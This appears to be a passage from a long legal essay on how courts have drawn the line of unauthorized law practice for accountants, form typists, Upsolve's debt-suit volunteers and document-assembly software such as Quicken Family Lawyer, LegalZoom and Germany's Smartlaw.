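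Under Peck's rule, an accountant could probably have answered most of Heinl's questions, since they arose while preparing a return. He would also have known this in advance, because an accountant can tell whether he is preparing a return more easily than whether a question is difficult. *Professional No-Man's Land* (Miller, 1959), a law review note on the dispute, likewise finds the incidental test simpler to apply and says that asking what an average intelligent layman could do adds no certainty. But Peck's rule gives taxpayers less protection, because it allows the person preparing a return to answer a question about the taxpayer's marriage, even though the answer may be bad.

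### The accountant who read a hundred cases

Reuben Agran, a certified public accountant in Los Angeles, readily saw that the 1948 tax return of his clients, Morris and Helen Shapiro, raised a hard question. The Shapiros had rented a building to a used-car dealer and guaranteed a bank against losses on the dealer's financing. When the dealer got into financial trouble, the bank charged $43,260.56 in losses to the Shapiros' deposit. Agran deducted the loss on the return and applied the unused part to earlier years, which entitled the Shapiros to refunds.

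A Treasury agent later decided that the loss did not qualify and said the couple owed another $15,000. Agran spent about four days reading more than a hundred cases and argued to the agent that it did. The agent reduced his proposal to $6,280, and a second agent accepted Agran's position, leaving the couple owing only $200 for unrelated errors. Agran billed the Shapiros $2,000 and sued when they did not pay.

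The trial court awarded Agran the full amount, but the appellate department of the Los Angeles Superior Court reversed the award in *Agran v. Shapiro* (1954). Judge Patrosso found that Agran had not practiced law by preparing the Shapiros' ordinary returns, which were so simple that an untrained layman might have done them. But nobody questioned the amount of the disputed loss or how it arose, so the only issue there was whether it came from a business that the Shapiros regularly carried on, within the meaning of the tax code. Patrosso adopted Matson's test and held that this was a difficult question of law, so Agran could not collect for that part of his work, although it had succeeded.

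Patrosso drew his evidence of difficulty partly from Agran, who had testified that it was "a tough case" and described his research at length. Agran had also told the Shapiros early on that he could not set his fee because the Treasury would probably investigate. He knew the question was hard before he finished answering it, which makes *Agran* a fairly good case for the test. But the test also gives preparers an unfortunate incentive to do less research, since the Shapiros would have had less proof that Agran had practiced law if he had claimed the loss without researching it.

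Patrosso also relied on the many times courts and the Treasury had considered similar losses. That evidence does not depend on how careful the preparer was, but it is ambiguous, because a long line of cases can show that a question is unsettled or can settle it so thoroughly that anyone can look up the answer.

He found further support in a statement of principles that lawyers' and accountants' organizations had approved in 1951. It advised accountants to send clients to a lawyer when the interpretation of the law was uncertain. Judge Bishop agreed with the result in *Agran* but disagreed with Matson's criticism of the Bercu decision. He thought neither case supplied a standard for every situation.

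Many accountants objected to being treated as ordinary laymen. According to Miller, some members of both professions argued that certified public accountants deserved separate treatment because they had to pass a difficult examination in law and follow a code of ethics. Miller replied that realtors, insurance agents and other specialists could then ask for the same treatment. They could, but the objection is weak if those specialists can pass a comparable examination and can lose their licenses for misconduct. Matson justified licensing lawyers on similar grounds: ability, character and supervision.

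### Federal licenses and the limits of state law

Agran already had a license of this kind, because the Treasury had enrolled him as an agent who could represent taxpayers before the department. He argued that California could not take that right away. Patrosso rejected the argument because the Treasury's rules included a provision that nothing in them authorized nonlawyers to practice law. He read this to mean that some representation before the Treasury was legal work, which enrolled agents could not do unless they were lawyers.

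Accountants saw the decision as a threat to their work before the Treasury. Three bills to protect them failed in Congress, Miller reports, but the Treasury stated that enrolled agents had represented clients satisfactorily and should be able to continue. The Treasury also told them to respect the division of work in the 1951 statement of principles.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the broader question in a patent case, *Sperry v. Florida* (1963). Sperry, a nonlawyer registered with the U.S. Patent Office, represented inventors from an office in Tampa. Florida's highest court ordered him to stop. Chief Justice Warren accepted that preparing patent applications for others was law practice under Florida law. Citing *Gardner* among other cases, he also accepted that Florida could have prohibited it in the absence of federal law. But Congress had let the Patent Office authorize nonlawyers, and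 a state could not forbid what a federal license allowed. The protection covered only work reasonably necessary for preparing and pursuing patent applications, so Florida kept control over the rest of Sperry's legal work.

*Sperry* also casts some doubt on Matson's assumption that hard legal questions need a lawyer. Matson had argued that a narrow specialist without general legal training could not protect the public. His one example was a case in which two Minnesota lawyers won a ruling on the sale of farm animals that reportedly saved farmers millions of dollars in tax. *Sperry* concerned patent applications, which the Supreme Court had long considered among the hardest legal instruments to draft accurately. Of the 7,544 people registered with the Patent Office in November 1962, 1,801 were not lawyers. The office had reported "no significant difference" between lawyers and nonlawyers in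 ability or ethical conduct.

The Patent Office was defending its own system, but it saw the work of both groups and had less to gain from the comparison than either did. Its experience suggests that a specialist can meet Matson's three requirements without becoming a lawyer. It does not show that untrained people can handle such questions, because patent agents had to pass a rigorous examination. The office could also suspend or disbar them.

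*Sperry* did not settle the position of tax advisers. Warren mentioned *Agran* only in a footnote on disagreements among state courts, and the Treasury's rules still contain the sentence on which Patrosso relied, as shown in *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2002) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. In 1965, however, Congress passed a statute that lets certified public accountants represent people before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to *Agency Practice Act*, a summary by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The statute neither grants nor denies that right to anyone else. Together with *Sperry*, it would probably protect an accountant who did today what Agran did in his meetings with the Treasury's agents.

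Conway would have a weaker claim, because he only prepared returns. In 2011 the IRS tried to require paid preparers to pass an exam and take at least 15 hours of classes a year. It expected the rules to cover 600,000 to 700,000 people. Three preparers sued, and in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al* (2014), Judge Kavanaugh of the D.C. Circuit held that the rules were not authorized by a statute about people who represent taxpayers before the Treasury. A preparer helps a taxpayer complete a return but does not represent anyone, so preparing a return is not in itself practice before the agency.

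The case implies that an ordinary preparer has no federal license comparable to Sperry's, though it was not about unauthorized practice of law. Federal law therefore probably protects an accountant who argues a difficult tax question with the IRS, but a preparer who answers one on a farmer's return may still have to satisfy Matson's test.

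## Helpers with court forms, from Brumbaugh (1978) to Upsolve (2025)

Courts that let publishers sell self-help books and forms also had to decide how much sellers and typists could help customers use them. These cases involved divorce and eviction papers. In a New York case that began in 2022, the nonprofit Upsolve argued that the Constitution protects volunteers who follow a written guide to help people answer debt collection lawsuits.

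### A book and a divorce kit

Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate* offered forms and instructions to people who wanted to keep their property out of probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The New York County Lawyers Association argued that Dacey was practicing law by selling the book. A lower court agreed, but in 1967 the state's highest court reversed the decision and adopted the opinion of a lower-court judge who had dissented.

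In *People v. Landlords Professional Services*, Benke (1989) decided a similar question in California and quoted the main argument of the dissenter in Dacey's case. The dissenter argued that Dacey sold his book to the public at large and had no contact with his readers, let alone a relationship of trust, whereas the essence of legal practice was "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation." On this view, the publisher did not become a reader's lawyer even if the reader took a general rule in the book as the answer to his own problem.

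This reasoning does not depend on how hard the legal questions are. Estate planning can raise harder questions than those Conway answered for the truck farmer, and a mistake in a popular book can hurt far more people than a mistake by one adviser. A better justification is that readers know the author has never seen their papers, so they have some reason to check whether the advice fits.

Oregon's supreme court followed Dacey's case in *Oregon State Bar v. Gilchrist* (1975). The defendants sold do-it-yourself divorce kits containing forms and a manual. They also ran a typing service that filled in the forms from a questionnaire or an interview, after which customers handled the rest themselves. The court let the defendants advertise and sell the kits but banned them from giving customers any personal help with choosing the forms, filling in any part of them or using them to solve marital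 problems.

A customer who cannot tell whether she is the "petitioner" or the "respondent" may need only a one-sentence explanation, which the seller could print in the manual but not say to her.

### Marilyn's Secretarial Service

Marilyn Brumbaugh advertised in Florida newspapers as "Marilyn's Secretarial Service," offering to type papers for do-it-yourself divorces, wills and bankruptcies. According to the Florida Supreme Court's opinion in *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), she helped several hundred people get uncontested divorces in two years and charged $50. She asked customers whether custody, child support or alimony was involved, picked one of four sets of papers and filled in the facts. Then she explained how to sign the papers, where to file them, how to arrange a hearing and what testimony the judge would need.

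Members of the bar had started the case without a customer's complaint, and none of Brumbaugh's customers thought she was a lawyer. She represented herself and argued that lawyers had a stake in the outcome because they had been "making money, running typing services, without proper licenses." She also said that the referee, a lawyer the court had appointed to hear the evidence, had jailed her for pleading the Fifth Amendment.

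Florida's rules had been stricter than Oregon's. In 1973 and 1974 the court had let people sell blank forms but not instructions for using them, and it had expressly rejected the reasoning in Dacey's case. It changed its mind in Brumbaugh. The U.S. Supreme Court had recently affirmed a right to represent oneself, and people who do so need information. Florida's law libraries already gave the public books, some by nonlawyers, that advised readers on what to choose in various situations. The legislature had also simplified divorce so that couples who agreed on terms would not need to spend much on lawyers.

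The court then specified which services Brumbaugh could keep offering and which she had to stop. The same limits applied to wills and real estate papers.

| Part of the work | What Brumbaugh could do | What she could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | Sell sample forms | Help a customer decide which forms to use |
| Instructions | Sell printed explanations written for the general public | Ask or answer questions about how best to fill in a customer's forms |
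| Typing | Copy what the customer had written down | Correct errors and omissions |
| Court procedure | Sell general printed information | Tell a customer where to file or how to present evidence |

The court justified this division by how much people rely on each kind of help. It assumed that most readers would not trust a booklet as much as an adviser, whereas Brumbaugh's customers "placed some reliance upon her" to prepare the papers properly. But customers rely on any typist to do the job properly. Brumbaugh's customers also knew she was not a lawyer, so they had the same reason for caution as someone reading a booklet.

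The best argument against Brumbaugh is that a wife who did not know she could claim alimony might say, when asked, that it was not involved, and Brumbaugh would then type papers that left it out. A lawyer would have asked about the couple's incomes and the length of the marriage before accepting that answer. But the court's rule does not protect this customer either, because if she buys a form and leaves the alimony section blank, Brumbaugh must type it as it is.

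The rule therefore prevents a typist from making a bad choice for a customer, but also from pointing out one the customer has made.

### Rosemary Furman and the rules after her

Rosemary Furman tested the *Brumbaugh* rule almost immediately. She sold divorce kits in Jacksonville, prepared court papers for no more than $50 and advertised in the local newspaper. In *The Florida Bar v. Furman*, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 1979, the bar did not contend that she had posed as a lawyer, harmed any customers or failed to do the work they had paid for. Furman said she gave no legal advice and only prepared the papers her clients wanted, and she argued that the rule violated the First Amendment.

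The court ruled against Furman, and she was before it again in 1984. Most people who want a divorce come to a typist with only an aim, such as keeping the house, and somebody has to turn that aim into a request a judge can grant. The aims were her clients' own, but the bar could say that Furman had chosen how to pursue them.

The controversy over Furman's cases led to changes in the rules. According to *Access to Courts and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, a Florida Bar Journal article, the bar's leaders came to believe that enforcement had to change, and in January 1985 the bar's president, Gerald Richman, suggested leaving it to public prosecutors. The next year the court limited the bar to seeking civil injunctions, though it restored one kind of contempt proceeding a decade later. In 1987 the court allowed nonlawyers "limited oral communications" with people completing court-approved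 forms, so form sellers could now point out errors in what customers had written.

The court relaxed the rule again in 1989 for two construction industry notices, although it had not approved those forms. The builders and suppliers who bought the service already understood the notices, and nobody had shown any harm. The decision fits the purpose of the rule better than *Brumbaugh* does, because the court considered what the customers knew. But in 1992 the court barred nonlawyers such as insurance agents from drafting living trusts, which people often use to avoid probate. These trusts are more complex than the notices and affect the beneficiaries as well as the customer.

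For forms the court has not approved, Florida's basic rule is still the one from 1978. Under the version The Florida Bar published in February 2026, a nonlawyer may type such a form by copying information the customer supplies in writing. A form's approval is a poor guide to whether a typist can recognize a missing date, but it is a sensible condition for some purposes because it means the court has already settled the form's wording.

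### An eviction service and a renewed judgment

California allows somewhat more help with court papers, but it also bars personal advice. Landlords Professional Services, which advertised evictions in Orange County for "as low as $65," gave more help than the state allows. In 1982 a landlord, Roberta Spiegel, went to its office for help evicting the tenants of an apartment. Bill Watts, an employee whose business card bore the title "Counselor," gave her a booklet and answered her questions. He told her that the three-day notice she had mailed to the tenants was insufficient, then completed and filed the court papers.

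That December an investigator from the district attorney's office called, posing as a property owner. He asked another employee, Jacqueline Sutake, whether he could turn off the utilities at his rental, and she said he could not. The trial court imposed $17,000 in penalties on the company for unfair competition and misleading statements.

Benke upheld the judgment because the company had advised individual clients about their own evictions, and its advertisement and business cards had created an "aura of expertise" that encouraged them to trust the advice. The company could lawfully have supplied forms, completed them at a client's specific direction and filed them. It could also have given clients a detailed manual with specific advice.

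The opinion makes little use of the difficult-question test, which California's highest court, quoting *Agran*, had endorsed for close cases in 1970. Benke conceded that an eviction "may not be the most difficult of procedures" but did not ask whether it took a trained legal mind to know that Spiegel's notice was inadequate. An experienced landlord might well have known. Benke did not think the case was close, apparently because the company had given personal advice in a legal proceeding.

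An aura of expertise is a reason to worry about customers, since people who trust an adviser are less likely to check the answer, but it does not show that the answer required much judgment. Sutake's advice about the utilities was probably also useful to the landlord and any tenant he had, whereas a typist who followed *Brumbaugh* would have had to avoid the question.

The company objected that a ban on legal advice could apply even to friends who discuss each other's problems. Benke replied that there was no known case of a court punishing a friend for this, so there was no need to decide the point. Sutake had also testified that a lawyer supervised her and reviewed most of her work before it was filed. The injunction allowed the company to prepare papers under a lawyer's direct supervision, but Benke did not explain why the existing supervision was insufficient.

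A later California ruling, which the law firm Severson summarizes, concerned a nonlawyer who renewed a court judgment for himself and several other creditors by filling in and filing an official form. The court considered this clerical because only one form existed for the purpose, the information was easy to find, and calculating the interest required only simple arithmetic.

This is among the clearest examples of clerical work in the cases. The people had already won, and the form asked for facts about the judgment rather than a choice among legal arguments. The use of only one form is weaker evidence that the work was clerical, because a single form can contain many choices, such as the 24 in New York's form for answering a debt suit.

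### Upsolve's volunteers and the one-page form

Debt suits make up about a quarter of the cases in New York's state courts. Defendants fail to appear in 70 to 90 percent of these suits, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025). The creditor then wins by default, even if the defendant owes less than claimed or nothing, and may be able to take part of the defendant's wages.

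Since at least 2015 the state has offered defendants a one-page answer form with checkboxes for raising defenses. Some boxes are simple, such as the one for disputing the amount of the debt. Others use terms like "unconscionability" (the contract is too unfair to enforce) and "laches" (the creditor waited unreasonably long to sue). The New York Times' *They Need Legal Advice on Debts* (2022) reported that the summons did not mention the form, which was available only in English.

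Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help people fill out a check-box form for answering a creditor's lawsuit. One prospective volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose neighbors often brought him their legal problems. The volunteers would use an 18-page guide with a plain-language script for each box. They would first decide whether a client could benefit from the program and explain the limits of the help. They would then advise the client on whether to answer the suit, ask questions to work out which boxes to check, and explain how to file the form and deliver it to the creditor.

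Lawyers and law professors with experience in debt cases helped Upsolve design the guide. Volunteers had to promise to work for free, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and refer anyone whose problem went beyond the guide to a lawyers' organization. They would not appear in court or file anything themselves.

Even so, both sides agreed that the volunteers would be practicing law. New York's definition of practicing law includes giving legal advice to particular clients, even for free. Green argues that Attorney General Letitia James could have avoided the lawsuit by accepting, as *Alfani* had suggested, that people may give their neighbors this kind of free help. James declined, so the courts had to decide whether the First Amendment protected the volunteers.

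### The free-speech challenge

In May 2022 Judge Paul Crotty of the federal trial court in Manhattan ordered the state not to enforce its unauthorized-practice rules against Upsolve's program while the case continued. He reasoned that the rules restricted the volunteers' speech because of its content, since a volunteer could tell a client to spend less and pay off the debt but not which boxes to check. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

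He thought New York could not meet that standard because it could require disclosures or targeted training instead of a full law license. He also compared the volunteers with the likely alternative, defendants filling in the form with no legal training. That comparison helps Upsolve because the state had designed the form for people without lawyers.

Some consumer law experts doubted that the program would address the main problem, arguing that many defendants default because the creditor never properly delivers the court papers. All three New Yorkers who submitted statements about their own default judgments had received no notice of the suits, so help with an answer form would have come too late. Crotty replied that the program did not have to solve the whole problem, and that the guide also directed clients to a form for asking the court to cancel a default judgment.

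The Second Circuit threw out the injunction in September 2025. Judge Richard Sullivan agreed that the state was restricting speech. James had argued that the law regulated the application of "legal knowledge, judgment, and skill" to a client's facts and affected speech only afterward. Sullivan answered that the law applied only when volunteers told a client their advice, since the state would presumably not prosecute them for working it out and keeping it to themselves.

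James's argument reasonably explained why the state licenses lawyers, since the danger comes from poor judgment. But Sullivan was right about what would trigger the law in this case. A volunteer could study a client's papers and reach a conclusion without breaking any rule, and would violate the law only by speaking.

Sullivan disagreed with Crotty's view that the law restricted speech based on its content. The law applied equally to advice for debtors and advice for creditors, and it left everyone free to discuss debt suits in public. Following *Brokamp v. James* (2023), which concerned licenses for mental-health counselors, he held that the restriction depended on the purpose and setting of the speech rather than its message. He sent the case back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law advances an important interest without burdening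 substantially more speech than necessary.

Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case in March 2026. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he noted that Upsolve could put its whole guide online, including the advice on when to use each defense, but could not apply it to one person's case, because that was where people were most likely to rely on bad advice. He also noted that volunteers could qualify for an exemption by finishing two semesters of law school and working in an approved program run by lawyers.

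This is close to the reasoning in *Brumbaugh*, and it has the same weakness. A debtor who finds the guide online may rely on it as heavily as one who hears it from a pastor, and may be more likely to misread it. But a pastor can persuade someone to accept advice that doesn't fit, and a state may reasonably want to know who is giving it. Still, two semesters of law school is a lot to ask of a volunteer who will help with a single page.

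Kaplan decided the case on the complaint, without requiring evidence from the state. Upsolve's lawyers objected in *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (McNamara and Sanz, 2026) that other federal appeals courts make governments prove that such restrictions are needed. The objection has some force, because the injunction had allowed Upsolve to run the program and there may have been results to examine. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, called the program successful. But Kaplan asked whether the license requirement was justified for this general kind of advice, whoever gave it, so the quality of the volunteers' advice did not matter.

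On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to review the 2025 ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day it decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Colorado counselor's free-speech case, reversing an appeals court's ruling for the state. Upsolve appealed Kaplan's dismissal and argues that *Chiles* undermines *Brokamp*, according to Shapiro's *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), filed in June. That second appeal was then before the Second Circuit, and the volunteers no longer had an injunction to protect them.

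### Whose judgment is in a script?

Both sides agreed that the volunteers would be practicing law, so no court had to decide whether following the script involved professional judgment. It probably does for some boxes on the form and not for others.

Some boxes require hardly any judgment. If a client says that the creditor is asking for too much, the volunteer can point to the box for disputing the amount. The client has supplied the fact, and the wording beside the box is nearly the same, so this help is much like typing what a customer has written.

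A box about the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing, is harder. Suppose the deadline is three years after the last payment. Whoever writes the script can have the volunteer ask when the client last paid, and check the box if that was more than three years before the suit. The writer has done most of the legal work by finding the rule and deciding which fact matters. When New York changed some of its deadlines, Upsolve updated its guide, so the volunteers did not have to work out the change themselves.

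However, the author has not advised the client. Someone who writes a guide for every debtor in New York is in much the same position as Dacey, and Kaplan accepted that Upsolve could publish its guide. Crotty's earlier injunction still protected two of the guide's expert advisers by name. If writing a script counted as professional judgment on behalf of everyone who later used it, the author of any detailed self-help book could be practicing law.

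The volunteer has to apply the script to the client's circumstances. A script makes a helper less likely to miss common issues, but it can't include questions its author didn't think of. Suppose the client stopped making regular payments four years ago but sent $20 last spring after a debt collector called. If the script covers small late payments, the volunteer can follow its instructions. If it doesn't, the volunteer has to notice that the $20 might affect the deadline and send the client to a lawyer. Bercu's critics raised the same difficulty about his tax advice.

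The volunteer also has to advise the client on whether to answer the suit. Answering is probably sensible for most people who would otherwise lose by default. But a client who owes the full amount may do better to negotiate, and deciding that requires a sense of her whole situation.

A good script moves most of the judgment from the volunteer to its author and leaves the volunteer with the unusual cases. The existing tests do not follow this division. Under *Brumbaugh*, a volunteer could not ask a client any of the questions, however simple. New York's rule also covers every box, because the advice goes to a particular person. The difficult-question test would separate the easy boxes from the hard ones, but Matson wrote it for helpers who charge, so by its terms it would not apply to a pastor who works for free.

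The division of work also makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistake. If a volunteer gives bad advice from the guide, he can say that he followed it, and its author can say that she never met the client. Crotty noted that New York law might let clients sue nonlawyers who harm them, for instance by breaching a duty of loyalty and care. A supervising lawyer would be easier to hold responsible, which is a better argument for supervision than the claim that every box needs a lawyer's knowledge. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a company turns the script into software, because there is then no volunteer to ask about the $20.

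## Software that writes legal documents, from Parsons (1999) to Smartlaw (2021)

A document program automates a script like the one Upsolve wrote for its volunteers. A customer answers questions on a screen, and the program produces a will, a lease or a bankruptcy petition. American federal courts ruled against the sellers of three such programs in 1999, 2007 and 2011, but Germany's highest civil court allowed a similar product in 2021.

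### Three questions and six wills

The authors of a document program write three things in advance: a questionnaire, a template with every clause a customer might need, and rules that connect answers to clauses. A very small program for writing wills could work like this:

| Question | If the customer answers yes | If the customer answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are you married? | Add a clause leaving everything to the spouse | Leave that clause out |
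| 2. Do you have children? | Add a clause leaving everything to the children if there is no surviving spouse, then ask question 3 | Add a clause leaving everything to the customer's parents if there is no surviving spouse, and skip question 3 |
| 3. Is any child under 18? | Add a clause naming a guardian | Leave that clause out |

The program then fills in the names. Only six combinations of answers are possible, so there are six possible wills apart from the names, and a book could have included all of them.

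Like Upsolve's script, the program cannot account for facts its questions don't cover. A man who raised a stepdaughter but never adopted her may answer that he has a child. A lawyer might ask whether he had adopted her, but the program, without that question, would write a will leaving his property to "my children," a phrase that may not legally include her.

Commercial programs have many more branches but work in the same way. Companies have sold them since the 1980s, according to *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026). One American service, LawHelp Interactive, has recently produced more than a million free sets of documents a year.

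### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas exemption

The Iowa company Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including leases, premarital agreements and seven kinds of will. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared in it to guide users. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the packaging promised to "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation." It also offered to work out which estate planning documents best met the user's needs.

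The committee that enforces the Texas rules on unauthorized practice of law, made up of six lawyers and three laypeople, sued Parsons and described its program as a "cyber-lawyer." The committee had also written to Nolo, a publisher of self-help legal materials, about one of its programs. Steven Gillers, who taught legal ethics at New York University, told Time in *A legal press in Texas* that many legal jobs were "cookie-cutter tasks" that a computer could easily take over, and he called this "the threat."

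Parsons argued that practicing law requires more personal contact than a publisher has with its customers. Judge Barefoot Sanders of the federal trial court in Dallas disagreed in January 1999. According to Casebriefs' summary, he ruled that even advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill and knowledge. He also rejected a free-speech defense and then banned sales of the program in Texas.

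The ruling departed less from precedent in Texas than it would have in New York, where the courts had let Norman Dacey sell his book on avoiding probate. A Texas appeals court had held in 1992 that a nonlawyer's manual on wills was itself unauthorized practice. If a book could count as unauthorized practice without any personal contact, a program that picked documents for its user was at least as likely to.

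The Texas legislature was already considering a bill to exempt both. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments. Supporters said programs gave people the same information as books in a more convenient form, and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about them. Opponents replied that a video lawyer who evaluates a customer's facts should need the same license as a live one. They added that customers harmed by a program, unlike those harmed by a lawyer, could not turn to the courts or the bar.

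The bill passed with the condition that the product "clearly and conspicuously" state that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It took effect immediately, while Parsons was appealing. On June 29, 1999, the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban and the judgment in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* because the law had changed. The court did not decide whether Sanders had read the old law correctly.

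The exemption is easy to apply and not circular, since anyone can check whether a product carries the warning. But it is this clear only because it ignores what the program does. A warning may stop a customer from mistaking software for a lawyer, but it will not help the man with the stepdaughter notice that his will is wrong.

A product's advertising can also contradict its warning. Quicken Family Lawyer included a warning that it could not provide specific information for a user's exact situation, but the warning appeared automatically only on first use, and the packaging promised tailored documents. Some opponents of the bill complained that it did nothing to stop such contradictions.

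### The exemptions Jayson Reynoso did not choose

In January 2002, Jayson Reynoso of California paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Its owner, Henry Ihejirika, was not a lawyer. The site described its software as "an expert system" that "knows the law" and offered a "Bankruptcy Vault" of loopholes. Reynoso typed in his income, debts and property, and the program generated a complete set of court forms.

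Among other things, the program selected Reynoso's exemptions, which determine what property a bankrupt person can keep. California offers two alternative lists of exemptions, and a person who chooses badly can lose a car or part of the value of a home. Reynoso's papers cited a section of the California code that he had never typed in, and the bankruptcy court found that he had not chosen the exemptions.

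The program also entered "Not Applicable" in the space for a paid preparer's name. It added a statement, under penalty of perjury, that Reynoso had prepared the papers himself and had received no legal advice. A bankruptcy trustee noticed errors in the petition, questioned him and learned about the website.

Federal law regulates nonlawyers who prepare bankruptcy papers for pay. In the Ninth Circuit case *In re Reynoso* (2007), Ihejirika's company argued that it had only supplied software and that its customer, Reynoso, had prepared his own papers. Judge Betty Fletcher rejected this argument because the program reworded Reynoso's answers and determined where they belonged on the forms. Her reasoning is close to the scrivener rule, and the argument might have succeeded if the program had only put his own words into the boxes he had picked.

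Fletcher then held that the company had practiced law without a license. She relied on the combination of its advertising, which claimed legal expertise, and its software, which chose the exemptions, picked the right schedule for each piece of information and supplied legal citations. She borrowed the phrase "aura of expertise" from the California eviction case and concluded that the company had offered "personalized—albeit automated—counsel."

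The choice of exemptions is the strongest of these reasons, because bankruptcy lawyers make that kind of decision for their clients. The advertising is weaker evidence, because the program would have chosen the same exemptions for Reynoso even if the site had promised nothing. Since Fletcher did not separate the two, a company that promised less could not tell from her opinion whether its software was lawful. In a footnote she declined to say whether "software alone, or other types of programs," would count as law practice.

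The company had to pay fines, refund its customers in the region and stop preparing petitions there. The lower court had found its services practically worthless, and the company had not challenged that finding in time. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer* takes the case to mean that a provider cannot defend legal advice by arguing that a program delivered it. That is a fair reading, but the case involved such a bad product and so much deception that it was a poor test of a careful program.

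### The people behind LegalZoom

Todd Janson of Missouri paid LegalZoom $121.95 for a will, and two other men paid it $249 for papers to set up a remodeling business. They sued on behalf of the company's Missouri customers, arguing that it had practiced law without a license. They did not object to the blank forms it also offered. None of the three men had dealt with a LegalZoom employee or thought he was getting legal advice.

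In *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described how LegalZoom's service worked. Lawyers licensed in other states had written the standard language. The questionnaire skipped questions that did not apply, so a customer without children was not asked about children. An employee checked the answers for spelling, gaps and inconsistencies, and contacted the customer about any factual problem. Software then assembled the document, and an employee fixed the page breaks and mailed it. Missouri customers who gave the same answers got the same document.

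Judge Nanette Laughrey ruled for LegalZoom only on patent and trademark applications. She compared the service with the printed divorce kits that Missouri's supreme court had allowed in 1978. Buyers of a kit selected the provisions they needed and understood that they were responsible for getting the document right. LegalZoom, however, advertised that it "takes over" after customers answer a few simple questions.

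She also wrote that the service was more than self-help because of "the role played by its human employees," not its use of the internet, in a passage quoted in Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*. She reasoned that an employee had used Missouri law to write the branching program, and that this human input created the document. She saw "little or no difference" between the program and a Missouri lawyer who questions a client and then drafts a document from the answers.

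Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting who also sold document software, thought it paradoxical to base a finding of law practice on proofreading. He was right about the staff, because checking spelling and page breaks is clerical on almost any view. Florida would not have let Marilyn Brumbaugh call a customer about an inconsistent answer, but such a call is valuable because it might stop the customer from signing a faulty will. If the staff's involvement makes a service unlawful, a company can protect itself by removing the only people who might catch a mistake.

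Adams also objected that people write printed kits too, so human input cannot distinguish a program from a kit. One of his readers answered that a kit's buyer has to work through the instructions and choose, while a website's customer only supplies facts. This is partly right, but LegalZoom also asked customers to make at least one legal choice. Its will questionnaire asked whether they wanted to protect their personal representative, the person who carries out the will, from liability. The only guidance on the screen was that most people had answered yes.

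Laughrey could have ruled against LegalZoom on a simpler ground from Missouri's older cases, which let real estate brokers fill in lawyer-approved forms only when that work was incidental to their business. LegalZoom also used lawyer-approved forms, but preparing documents for a fee was its business, so it would have failed that test whatever its staff did.

Balasubramani, in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*, points out that Laughrey still saw a factual question about LegalZoom's role, which a jury might have had to decide. The parties agreed to settle within weeks, before a jury could consider it. The court's *Preliminary Approval Order* of November 2011 covered Missouri residents who had paid for documents since December 2004, from wills and divorce papers to pet protection agreements. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled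 on her reasoning, though a bankruptcy court in Maryland was still citing it in 2022.

### Germany's contract generator

Wolters Kluwer, a large legal publisher, sold a contract generator called Smartlaw to German consumers and businesses. Users answered questions, mostly by choosing from a list, and the program added or removed stored passages to produce a draft. Wolters Kluwer advertised documents "in lawyer quality" and told customers that they needed no legal know-how "because we have it," claims at least as strong as LegalZoom's. The Hamburg bar association sued to stop the service.

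Germany's Legal Services Act, in force since 2008, defines a legal service as an activity in the "concrete affairs of others" that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. Meyer and Luz Barreiros (2025) explain in *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* that this definition excludes advice to the general public, which concerns nobody's concrete affairs. It also excludes applying a rule in a way that is self-evident to laypeople, an exception that resembles Justice Matson's standard for tax questions.

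The publisher argued that no concrete case existed when the program was written, and that users later applied its general instructions to their own affairs, much as they would with a book of forms. It also pointed out that Germans had been using software to prepare tax returns for more than 20 years. The bar association replied that the program produced an individual contract and that the advertising led customers to expect work of a lawyer's quality.

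The regional court in Cologne ruled for the bar association in 2019 and banned the generator. A higher court in the city reversed the ban in 2020, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the reversal on September 9, 2021. According to the court's official summary in the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2021), a program does not provide a legal service when it retrieves standardized clauses based on answers the user selects.

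The Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, which lost the case, explained the court's reasoning the same day in *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021). The court found that the algorithm guiding customers through the program was not acting in anyone else's concrete affairs, and it considered what customers expect. The association stressed that the publisher had promised an "individual contract" made in cooperation with a lawyer. Similar promises had helped decide *Reynoso* and *Janson* against the companies.

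### When a general rule meets one person's answers

The American and German courts disagreed about what happens when a user answers the program's questions. The publisher of a will program decides for all users that parents of young children should name a guardian. When a mother clicks "yes," the program puts a guardian clause in her will. Laughrey compared this to a lawyer questioning a client. The German court reasoned that the publisher had finished its legal work before the user arrived, and that the user applied the result to her own affairs.

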